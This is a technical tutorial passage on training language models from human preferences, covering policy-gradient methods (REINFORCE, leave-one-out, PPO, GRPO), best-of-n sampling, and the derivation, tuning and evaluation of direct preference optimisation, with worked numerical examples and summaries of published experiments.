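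## Training the language model against the reward model

A reward model can score any number of new answers without another human judgment. In each round of training, the language model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make the high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is still to maximise the reward minus the KL penalty, and training gradually approaches the closed-form optimum.

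### The update for a whole answer

Let θ stand for the model's weights. Subtracting the penalty from the reward of each answer gives a penalised reward:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The objective J for one prompt is the average of R over the model's own answers. To improve it, training needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises J fastest. The gradient is a sum over every possible answer, but the identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns that sum into an average, which training can estimate from samples:

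$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

R also depends on the weights, through the penalty. But the extra term this adds is −β times the average of ∇log π, which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1. Training can therefore treat R as a fixed number. For the same reason, subtracting a baseline b from R leaves the average unchanged, provided b does not depend on the sampled answer. The difference R − b is called the *advantage*. One update has four steps:

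1. Sample an answer from the current model.
2. Score it with the reward model and subtract the KL penalty.
3. Subtract the baseline to get the advantage.
4. Change the weights to raise the answer's log-probability if the advantage is positive, or lower it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to its size.

This is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. The baseline reduces noise in the updates. Suppose the model in the running example stores one adjustable number, a *logit*, for each answer, and each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Starting from the reference policy, with one sampled answer and a step size of 1, the average change in C's logit is 0.26. Without a baseline, the standard deviation of that change is 0.68. If the reward model had scored the answers 10, 11 and 12 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the average would still be 0.26, but the standard deviation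 would be 4.67. Using the expected reward as the baseline reduces the standard deviation to 0.40 in both cases.

### One update on the example

Suppose the model answers the question about the sky four times and gives A, A, B and C. A *leave-one-out* baseline compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the other three. The policy still equals the reference policy, so the KL penalty is zero.

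| Sampled answer | Reward | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| C | 2 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

Each answer's logit changes by the sum of its advantages divided by four, which is −0.5 for A, +0.083 for B and +0.417 for C. With a step size of 1, the probability of A falls from 0.5 to 0.325, B rises from 0.3 to 0.350, and C rises from 0.2 to 0.325. The expected reward rises from 0.7 to 1.0.

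Some of this improvement was luck. The exact gradient would have changed the logits by −0.35, +0.09 and +0.26, and if all four samples had been A, the logits would not have changed at all.

The penalty affects the updates from the second one on. C is now 1.63 times as likely as under the reference policy, so its penalised reward is 2 − log 1.63 = 1.51. A has become less likely, which raises its penalised reward from 0 to 0.43. The difference between them has shrunk from 2 to 1.08. At the optimum, all three answers have the same penalised reward of 1.03, so every advantage is zero and the updates stop.

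A real model uses the same weights for all its answers, rather than a separate logit for each. Making C more likely therefore also changes the probability of similar answers, including answers to other prompts.

### Baselines, clipping and memory

The simplest baseline for REINFORCE is a moving average of rewards across all prompts. But the scores include an arbitrary constant that differs between prompts. In the earlier example, where the answers about tides scored 7 higher than those about the sky, the average would be near 4.5, and every answer about the sky would get a negative advantage. The updates are still right on average but very noisy. The leave-one-out baseline averages the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that excluding an answer from its own baseline also keeps the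 gradient estimate unbiased.

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) was the standard choice in early RLHF. Its baseline comes from a value network, usually another copy of the language model, which learns to predict the final penalised reward after each token. PPO also takes several gradient steps on each batch of answers, and limits how far these steps can move the policy. It computes the ratio ρ between an action's current probability and its probability when sampled, and maximises

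$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

A is the advantage, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε often 0.2. Once an action's ratio passes the limit in the desired direction, its gradient becomes zero. In the example, treating each answer as one action, the ratios after the first step are 0.65 for answer A, 1.17 for answer B and 1.63 for answer C. A second step on the same batch would get no gradient from answers A or C and would only make answer B more likely.

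The company DeepSeek introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which keeps the clipping but has no value network. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The four rewards in the example give advantages of −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. Without the division, these would be the leave-one-out advantages multiplied by a constant, here ¾. Lambert describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division.

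Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 give the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2. This may help when a reward model ranks answers correctly but scores them almost equally, which Razin and colleagues found slows training. But it amplifies meaningless differences just as much. The division also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward when scores are close together, because GRPO usually adds the penalty after dividing. A group with a standard deviation of 0.083 therefore trains as if β were 0.083 times its nominal value.

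| Method | Baseline | Models in memory during training | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Moving average of rewards | Policy, reference policy, reward model | No |
| Leave-one-out | Mean of the other answers to the prompt | Policy, reference policy, reward model | No |
| PPO | Value network's prediction at each token | Policy, reference policy, reward model, value network | Yes |
| GRPO | Group mean, then division by the standard deviation | Policy, reference policy, reward model | Yes |

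The value network takes up memory and must also be trained. Leave-one-out and GRPO don't use a value network, but they have to generate several answers to every prompt.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest reward model score, without changing any weights. With n = 4 and the reference policy from the example, the result is A only if all four samples are A, which happens 6% of the time. The result is C 59% of the time and B the remaining 35%. The expected reward is 1.53 and the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.56. No policy with that divergence could achieve an expected reward above 1.55.

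The drawback is that the model must generate n answers every time someone asks a question. Developers can instead generate the answers during training and fine-tune the model on the winning ones, a method known as rejection sampling. One version, RAFT, repeats the process with fresh samples. It discards the losing answers, whereas leave-one-out training also uses them.

### Whole answers or single tokens

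The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum:

$$R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The whole answer is one action on the left side, while each token is an action on the right side, where the state is the prompt and the text so far. A token-level algorithm would normally multiply each term by the total reward received from that token onwards. But if the only reward comes at the end, this total is R for every token, and the two sides describe the same update.

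The equivalence also depends on deterministic transitions. Writing a token only adds it to the text, so the probability of an answer is the product of the model's probabilities for each token. Token-level methods apply the KL penalty at each token and can leave out penalties from earlier tokens, which the current token cannot affect. Leaving them out changes the noise in the update but not its average.

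Token-level credit could still make learning faster. Suppose B and C begin with the same sentence, and C then explains sunsets. Under the reference policy, the expected reward is 0.7 before the model writes anything and 1.4 after that sentence. If the model stops there, it has produced B, which has a whole-answer advantage of 0.3, so whole-answer training makes both the sentence and the decision to stop more likely. A perfect value network would separate the two, giving +0.7 to the sentence and −0.4 to stopping. Whole-answer training reaches the same result on average, because samples of C make continuing more likely, but it needs more samples. An inaccurate value network, however, can introduce errors in the credit that more samples do not correct.

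### Conversations and tools

A clarifying question may score poorly as an answer but lead to a much better answer on the next turn. Training that scores each reply separately discourages such questions.

A whole conversation cannot be treated as one action in a bandit problem, because the model does not choose the user's messages or what tools return, such as search results and program output. The policy gradient still works, because these responses do not depend directly on the model's weights, and training can leave their tokens out of the update. But two attempts from the same starting prompt may get different rewards because the user or tool responded differently, which makes group baselines noisier.

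The closed-form optimum no longer applies either. It multiplies the probability of each complete text by exp(r/β), which in a conversation would make helpful user messages more likely as well as helpful replies, but the model controls only its replies. RLHF normally omits discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards, but Lambert suggests it may become useful again as models take long sequences of real actions.

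### Does training need PPO's extra machinery?

The developers of PPO had in mind agents that start with random weights, for which one bad update can undo earlier learning. A language model starts from a far better position, so Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested in *Back to Basics* whether it still needs PPO's protection against such updates. They trained Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) to summarise Reddit posts, and both Pythia and Llama (7 billion) on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with reference answers from the datasets. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

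| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Token-level policy gradient, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RAFT, four samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| Leave-one-out, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Leave-one-out, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

REINFORCE, which treats the whole answer as one action, won slightly more often than the token-level method in all three columns, although with about 1,000 test prompts per column, differences of 0.3 and 1.5 points are within sampling error. Leave-one-out did better still, which fits the argument that a baseline should come from the same prompt, but it also used more answers per prompt.

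Two further tests help explain PPO's results. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the reward. Making the updates rely more on the value network's predictions, and less on the reward the answer finally received, lowered the reward.

The evidence that PPO performs worse is more convincing than the evidence for how much worse. On the dialogue data, Llama's answers after PPO training averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 after leave-one-out training with four samples, so the PPO run may have gone wrong in a way that better tuning would have prevented. The study did not have people judge the final answers or examine overoptimisation. An algorithm that raises the learned reward faster could also overoptimise sooner.

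Practice has since moved partly in the same direction. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) present PPO and REINFORCE as alternatives, both in use, and repeat the argument that gradients in language model training are not noisy enough to justify PPO's cautious updates. According to Lambert, whose book was updated in September 2026, many developers run PPO and GRPO with a single gradient step per batch. ρ then equals 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping never takes effect. Exceptions include DAPO, which takes 16 steps per batch, and the Tülu 3 project, which used four for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters but only one, to keep training stable, for its 405-billion-parameter model.

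Large training systems have also created a new reason for correction, because they often generate answers and update weights on separate processors. The answers may therefore come from slightly outdated weights, and even with identical weights, the two sets of processors can compute slightly different token probabilities. Developers now commonly multiply each token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at a value such as 2. GSPO replaces the per-token ratios in GRPO with a single length-adjusted ratio for the whole answer, because per-token ratios can be unstable in very large models.

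Whether a value network is worth training is still an open question. Lambert also describes VAPO, which trains the value network before reinforcement learning begins and has shown promise relative to GRPO. VAPO and DAPO were developed mainly for reasoning problems, where a program can check the final answer, so their results are weaker evidence about training with rewards learned from human comparisons.

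### Setting β and monitoring a run

No formula gives the right β for a real model. Developers usually train with several values and compare how much reward each run gains for its KL divergence. In the example, the exact optimum for each β gives:

| β | Expected reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 1.97 | 1.47 |

Reducing β from 2 to 1 adds 0.32 to the reward and 0.24 to the divergence. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.25 adds only 0.21 to the reward but 0.55 to the divergence. These are true rewards, and with a learned reward model the gains at the lowest β are also the least trustworthy. Early systems often adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target, but Lambert reports that most now keep β fixed. A good value for one algorithm may not suit another. When Ahmadian and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to between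 0.25 and 1, RAFT gained less reward than leave-one-out training and moved further from the reference policy.

During a run, developers estimate the KL divergence by averaging the log ratio of the two policies over sampled answers. They plot it alongside the reward, because further training is probably not worth the risk if the divergence keeps growing when the reward has almost stopped rising. With a group baseline, counting the prompts on which every answer scores the same also helps, since these prompts contribute only the penalty.

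Answer length can reveal problems that don't show up in the average reward. If the system cuts off answers at a maximum length, the reward model scores unfinished text, which it may never have seen in training. Lambert recommends scoring only finished answers and giving the others a fixed penalty. Length can also drift because of how the code averages the loss. Standard GRPO divides each answer's loss by its number of tokens, so each token in a four-token answer gets a weight of 0.25, compared with 0.14 in a seven-token answer. This discourages bad long answers less per token than bad short ones.

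These numbers cannot replace reading the answers. Training raises the learned reward by design, so a higher score is weak evidence of better quality. Reading a few dozen summaries alongside their sources would have exposed the copying in the summarisation model of Ziegler and colleagues. Developers should read answers to the same prompts at regular intervals, including some of the highest-scoring answers, where errors in the reward model are most likely to show.

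## Direct preference optimisation: derivation and training

Reinforcement learning moves a policy towards the closed-form optimum in small steps, and each step needs fresh answers and a reward model to score them. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither. It trains the policy towards the same optimum directly on the comparisons, with almost the same loss that fits a reward model. This works because the closed-form solution, which gives the optimal policy for a known reward, can be rearranged to give the reward for a known optimal policy, up to a constant for each prompt.

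### From the optimal policy to a loss

For any reward r, the optimal policy under the KL penalty is

$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

$$\log\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

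This is no use by itself, because nobody can compute Z. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z depends on the prompt alone. In the difference between two answers to the same prompt, the two β log Z terms cancel:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\star}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\star}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

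Inserting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of a human choice in terms of two policies:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\star}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\star}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

The optimal policy is still unknown. The last step puts the model in training, π_θ, in its place and looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

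$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by β log(π_θ/π_ref), the *implicit reward* of an answer. The implicit reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative if less likely.

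In the example with β = 1, the optimal policy has these implicit rewards:

| Answer | True reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (vague) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B (correct, bare) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C (correct, explained) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

Each implicit reward is the true reward minus log Z, where log Z is 1.027. The gaps from A to B and from B to C are both 1, the same as for the true rewards. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy changes and its implicit rewards become −1.306, −0.306 and 0.694, but the gaps are still 1.

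Z cancels only if both answers respond to the same prompt. Comparing an answer about the sky with an answer about tides would leave two different values of Z in the formula. DPO can also use rankings of several answers to one prompt. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best answer from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. Z cancels in each choice, which gives a DPO loss for rankings.

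### Does this form restrict the reward?

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent the same preferences as a separate reward model that can output any scores, even though DPO's implicit rewards come from probabilities, which must sum to 1. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. As explained earlier, such a difference affects neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. The theorem states that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref).

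To prove this, we subtract β log Z(x) from any reward r. The result is equivalent to r because the subtracted amount depends only on the prompt, and by the derivation above it equals β log(π*/π_ref). Each class therefore contains at least one reward of this form. If a class contained two, built from policies π and π′ and differing by f(x), then π′ would equal π multiplied by exp(f(x)/β). Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so that factor must be 1, which means f is 0 and the two rewards are the same.

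In the example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and rewards of 10, 11 and 12 belong to the same class, and both reduce to −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. DPO therefore fixes the constant that a separate reward model leaves arbitrary for each prompt.

The theorem assumes that β is positive and that the reference policy gives every answer some probability. Language models meet the second condition in principle, although many of the probabilities are tiny. Zeng and colleagues point out that when this condition fails, DPO can give probability to an answer that the reference policy never produces, which the KL penalty would forbid. The last step of the derivation allows this, because the loss does not require π_θ to be optimal for any reward.

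The derivation also assumes that the policy can take any form, with each answer's probability free to change separately. Real models use the same weights for all their answers, so changing one answer's probability can change others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that if no setting of the weights matches the true reward, DPO settles on the closest reward the model can express, and which reward is closest depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

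Their three-answer counterexample applies directly to the question about the sky. Suppose a model starts with equal probabilities for A, B and C and has a single adjustable number θ. It multiplies B's probability by exp(θ) and C's by exp(−θ), then rescales all three to sum to 1. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and B. With β = 1, DPO raises θ to about 1, because that reproduces people's preference for B over A. The model then answers A 24% of the time, B 67% and C 9%. It favours B over C although people prefer C, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.85.

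More data would not help, since the example already assumes unlimited comparisons and choices that follow Bradley-Terry exactly. A separate reward model could learn all three rewards from the same data, and training against it would lower θ. A language model has billions of parameters, so the example proves that the failure is possible but not that it is common. Gopalan and colleagues report that a version of DPO with extra variables, designed to avoid the problem, matched held-out human preferences better than ordinary DPO on real language models.

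### What one update does

Write r̂ for the implicit reward. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb E\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, raising the preferred answer's log-probability and lowering the rejected answer's. Each pair's weight is the predicted probability of the choice the person did not make, σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)), as in reward-model training.

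Before the first update, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is 0. Every pair then has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and a weight of 0.5. Afterwards both depend on the *margin*, the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's:

| Margin | State of the pair | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Ranked wrongly, with confidence | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | Undecided, as at the start | 0.693 | 0.5 |
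| 1 | Ranked correctly | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 4 | Ranked correctly, with confidence | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Suppose a person prefers C to A, and the model stores one logit for each answer, as in the earlier example of reinforcement learning. With β = 1 and a step size of 1, C's logit rises by 0.5 and A's falls by 0.5. A's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.325, and C's rises from 0.2 to 0.353. B's also rises slightly, from 0.3 to 0.322, although nobody judged it, because A lost more probability than C gained. The margin between C and A is now 1, so another vote for C over A would have a weight of 0.269, compared with 0.731 for a vote for A over C.

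Because these weights change with the margin, DPO learns the size of a reward difference as well as its direction. The true difference between C and A is 2, so 88.1% of people choose C. When the margin reaches 2, each vote for C has a weight of 0.119 and each vote for A has a weight of 0.881. The total weight of the votes for C then equals that of the fewer votes for A, so the margin stops growing.

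When a pair has only one vote, no vote favours the other answer, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, just as it did for a reward model fitted to ten unanimous raters. In DPO, minimising the loss therefore increases the ratio between the two answers' probabilities without bound, for any positive β. Shared weights and short training limit this growth, as they do for a reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weight. On Reddit posts, the trained model produced summaries consisting mostly of the word "when", repeated dozens of times. Log-probabilities have no lower bound, so training can always improve the objective by making rejected answers less likely, even after the model has stopped writing sensible text. DPO's weight, by contrast,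 shrinks towards zero once a pair has a large margin.

### Preparing the model and the pairs

Developers first choose the reference policy, normally a model they have already fine-tuned on demonstrations, and start training from a copy of it. Ideally, the same model wrote the answers that people compared. For Anthropic's dialogue data, whose answers came from an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred answers alone, which made the reference policy more like the one that produced the data. In its guide *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the company Thinking Machines similarly advises users of its training service to begin with a light round of fine-tuning or to collect comparisons of the model's own answers.

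Each training record contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in the open-source library TRL, lists a default limit of 1,024 tokens per text, and the software discards anything after that. This setting is worth checking when answers are long, because if two answers begin alike and differ in their conclusions, the default could remove the part that decided people's choice.

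Each update needs four log-probabilities per pair, one for each answer under each of the two policies. Each is a sum over the answer's tokens, so DPO treats the whole answer as one action, as in the contextual bandit. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability is −100 under the reference policy and −98 under the current one, and the rejected answer's is −90 under the reference policy and −95 under the current one. The log ratios are 2 and −5, which differ by 7. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.7, the loss is 0.403 and the weight is 0.332.

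The reference policy never changes, so developers can calculate its log-probabilities once before training and then remove it from memory. That leaves one model in memory, whereas PPO needs four. DPO also generates no answers during training, which Zeng and colleagues consider the main reason it is easier to implement than reinforcement learning.

### Choosing β and the learning rate

The usual settings have changed little since 2023:

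| Setting | Original experiments | Current TRL defaults |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 (0.5 for Reddit summaries) | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Warm-up | 150 steps | None |
| Pairs per batch | 64 | 8 per processor |
| Optimiser | RMSprop | AdamW |

The learning rate sets the size of training steps, and DPO needs a low one. TRL's default for DPO is a fiftieth of the general default in Hugging Face's training software. Thinking Machines recommends a rate between 0.000001 and 0.00001, lower than for fine-tuning on demonstrations. Developers who train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model usually need a rate near the top of that range. Thinking Machines also suggests starting with β = 0.1.

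According to *Lecture 6* of Lambert's RLHF Book course, developers worked out the right data and settings for DPO only around the autumn of 2023, when the DPO-trained models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 prompted a wave of further research. TRL now offers 15 loss options. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many variants by their data, learning framework, constraint on the policy and the model property they aim to improve.

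In the DPO loss, β sets how far the log-probabilities must move to express a given difference in reward, and there is no separate KL penalty for it to multiply. For a reward difference of 1, the odds between the two answers must change by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

The second figure requires only a small change to each token's probability, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If both answers have 100 tokens, the model can reach that figure by making each token of the preferred answer about 5% more likely and each token of the rejected answer about 5% less likely. A smaller β still means a larger departure from the reference policy, as it does in reinforcement learning.

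Held-out loss is a poor way to choose β. In the ideal case, the lowest possible loss is the same for every β, because the differences between the best implicit rewards always equal the differences between the true rewards, but the policies that reach this loss can be very different. In the example, the optimal policy gives C 53% of the time when β = 1 and 80% when β = 0.5, and both fit people's choices perfectly. Developers therefore have to choose β by training models with several values and judging their answers.

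### Reading the logs and deciding when to stop

TRL records the average implicit reward of the preferred answers and of the rejected answers, the average margin between them, and the accuracy, which is how often the preferred answer in a pair has the higher implicit reward. Rising margins and accuracy show that the policy has moved away from the reference policy towards people's choices, but they do not show which answer the model would write.

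In the example with β = 4, the optimal policy gives A 41% of the time, B 32% and C 27%. Its implicit rewards rank every pair of answers as most people would, yet its most common answer, A, is the worst. In the calculation with four log-probabilities, the pair also counts as correctly ranked, but the rejected answer is 20 times as likely as the preferred one.

A margin can grow even when both answers are losing log-probability, as long as the rejected answer loses more. Hugging Face notes that training usually widens margins by making rejected answers less likely. Developers should therefore look at the averages for preferred and rejected answers separately.

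A model that reaches nearly 100% accuracy on the human comparisons it was trained on has probably memorised individual votes, because people's choices vary. In the example, even a perfect model would correctly predict an individual choice between C and A only 88% of the time, and a choice in either of the other two pairings 73% of the time.

The safest way to decide when to stop training is to hold out some pairs and stop when the loss on them no longer falls. Developers have to set this up themselves in TRL, which by default makes three passes through the data without evaluating the model on held-out pairs. They should also compare the model's answers from several stages of training, for the same reason as in reinforcement learning. In Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment, DPO reached its best results fairly quickly, and its answers then got slightly worse.

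### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on models with up to 6 billion parameters. The first task was to complete film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and the researchers used it to label six pairs of completions for each of 25,000 opening phrases. They trained a version of GPT-2 in 22 runs, using several methods and settings, and compared the reward each run gained for its KL divergence. DPO obtained the most reward at every level of divergence.

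DPO even did better than PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. That score was the true reward, so PPO's shortfall must have come from the optimisation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that DPO optimises well, but it shows little about learning from people, because the classifier's preferences were always consistent.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 judged each summary against one written by a person. When both models always chose the most likely next token, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. With more random sampling, PPO's win rate fell to that of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's fell much less. The researchers had barely tuned β, so DPO might have done better with more tuning.

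People also compared the two models' summaries and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. The judges were about two dozen volunteers, mostly Stanford students, who made 272 judgments on roughly 150 pairs of summaries. The sampling error for a sample this small is 3 to 4 percentage points, so DPO was probably better, but its lead could have been very small.

In the same study, GPT-4's verdict as judge depended on its instructions. It chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 54% of the time when told to look for a precise and concise summary, but 47% of the time when told only to pick the summary that covered the important points better, which would make PPO the winner. Rafailov and colleagues used the first version for their main results because it came closer to human judgment overall, but this sensitivity to wording makes DPO's four-point lead less secure.

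The researchers tested the models on unfamiliar material by having them summarise news articles without further training. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. This gap was larger than on Reddit posts, even though PPO had also trained on extra Reddit posts without comparisons.

The dialogue experiment contains no proper comparison with PPO. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model, but its answers were no better than those of the base Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They instead used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO matched or beat it. DPO was also the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 judged to be better than the preferred answers in the dataset.

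Some of the dataset's preferred answers were poor. One gave 7 plus 2 as 11. The DPO model correctly answered 9 but then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method", and GPT-4 chose 11 as the accurate answer.

Rafailov and colleagues did not know how DPO would work on much larger models, or whether a policy trained with it would handle unfamiliar prompts as well as one trained with an explicit reward model. They asked whether overoptimisation explained the slight decline late in the dialogue experiment, and noted that GPT-4's judgements depended on the wording of its instructions. Developers have since used DPO widely, but it has not outperformed PPO in every test. Zeng and colleagues cite a later test on Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%; the rest were ties.

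### A single estimate of the reward

DPO produces one policy, which defines a single implicit reward for each possible answer, but it does not show how much evidence supports each reward. If nine out of ten people prefer B to A, the best margin is 2.2, as it was for a reward model. If 900 out of 1,000 do, the best margin is the same and DPO trains the same policy, even though the standard error of the estimated margin falls from about 1.05 to about 0.11.

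DPO also assigns an implicit reward to answers that nobody compared. Suppose the dataset contains a huge number of comparisons between A and B and none that include C. Starting from the reference policy with β = 1 and one logit per answer, DPO ends with implicit rewards of −0.498 for A, 0.502 for B and 0.002 for C. The gap between A and B is correct, but C's value is left over from the reference policy and ranks C below B, although C's true reward is higher.

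An answer can therefore have an implicit reward near zero either because thousands of comparisons rank it in the middle or because it was never compared. Cautious and exploratory versions of DPO treat these cases differently, but they need an uncertainty estimate that the standard loss does not provide.

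## When direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning give different models

DPO and reinforcement learning against a reward model use the same comparisons and aim to maximise the same penalised objective. Under ideal conditions, they produce the same policy. In real training, several of those conditions do not hold, and each one that fails makes the two policies differ in a different way.

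### When both methods reach the same policy

Four conditions are enough:

1. Both methods use the same β and the same reference policy, which gives every answer some probability.
2. The comparisons determine a finite reward for every answer, apart from the constant for each prompt.
3. The policy can represent any set of probabilities, and the reward model any set of scores.
4. Both training runs reach their exact optimum.

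Because the two losses have the same form, both methods fit the same reward differences, and reinforcement learning turns those differences into the same policy that DPO finds. This holds even when the rewards are wrong. If an unlucky sample of votes exaggerates how much people prefer B to A, both methods make the same mistake, so noisy votes alone do not make them give different models.

The second condition fails in two ways. If no chain of comparisons connects an answer to the others, its reward could be anything. If one group of answers wins every comparison against the rest, the estimated gap between them is infinite.

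### Answers that nobody compared

Suppose people compare A with B a huge number of times and never judge C. With β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest when B is 1.631 times as likely as A. The loss does not depend on C at all, so these three policies fit the comparisons equally well:

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
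| Mostly C | 0.050 | 0.082 | 0.868 | 1.82 | 0.77 |
| Almost no C | 0.380 | 0.619 | 0.001 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

The second policy gets a high reward only because C happens to be the best answer. If C were a false answer with a reward of −2, the same policy would have an expected reward of −1.65, compared with −0.1 for the untrained model. C's probability stayed near its original 20% in the earlier version of this example because each answer had its own logit, but it can move far from 20% when the answers share weights.

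These comparisons also provide no evidence about C for fitting a reward model, but reinforcement learning limits the effect on the policy. Developers usually clip or normalise the scores, and they calculate the KL penalty on answers the policy produces, including C. Suppose the reward model scores A at −0.5, B at 0.5 and C anywhere from −1 to 1. With β = 1, the best policy for those scores gives C between 8% and 41% of the time, so even a badly wrong score in that range cannot make C nearly certain.

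Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *The Importance of Online Data*. Their global coverage condition is that no policy can make any answer more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. Under this condition, if the implicit reward has an average squared error of ε on the reference policy's answers, DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to C√ε. Reinforcement learning has a bound of the same form, but its limit only has to hold for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β, where R is the largest score the reward model can give.

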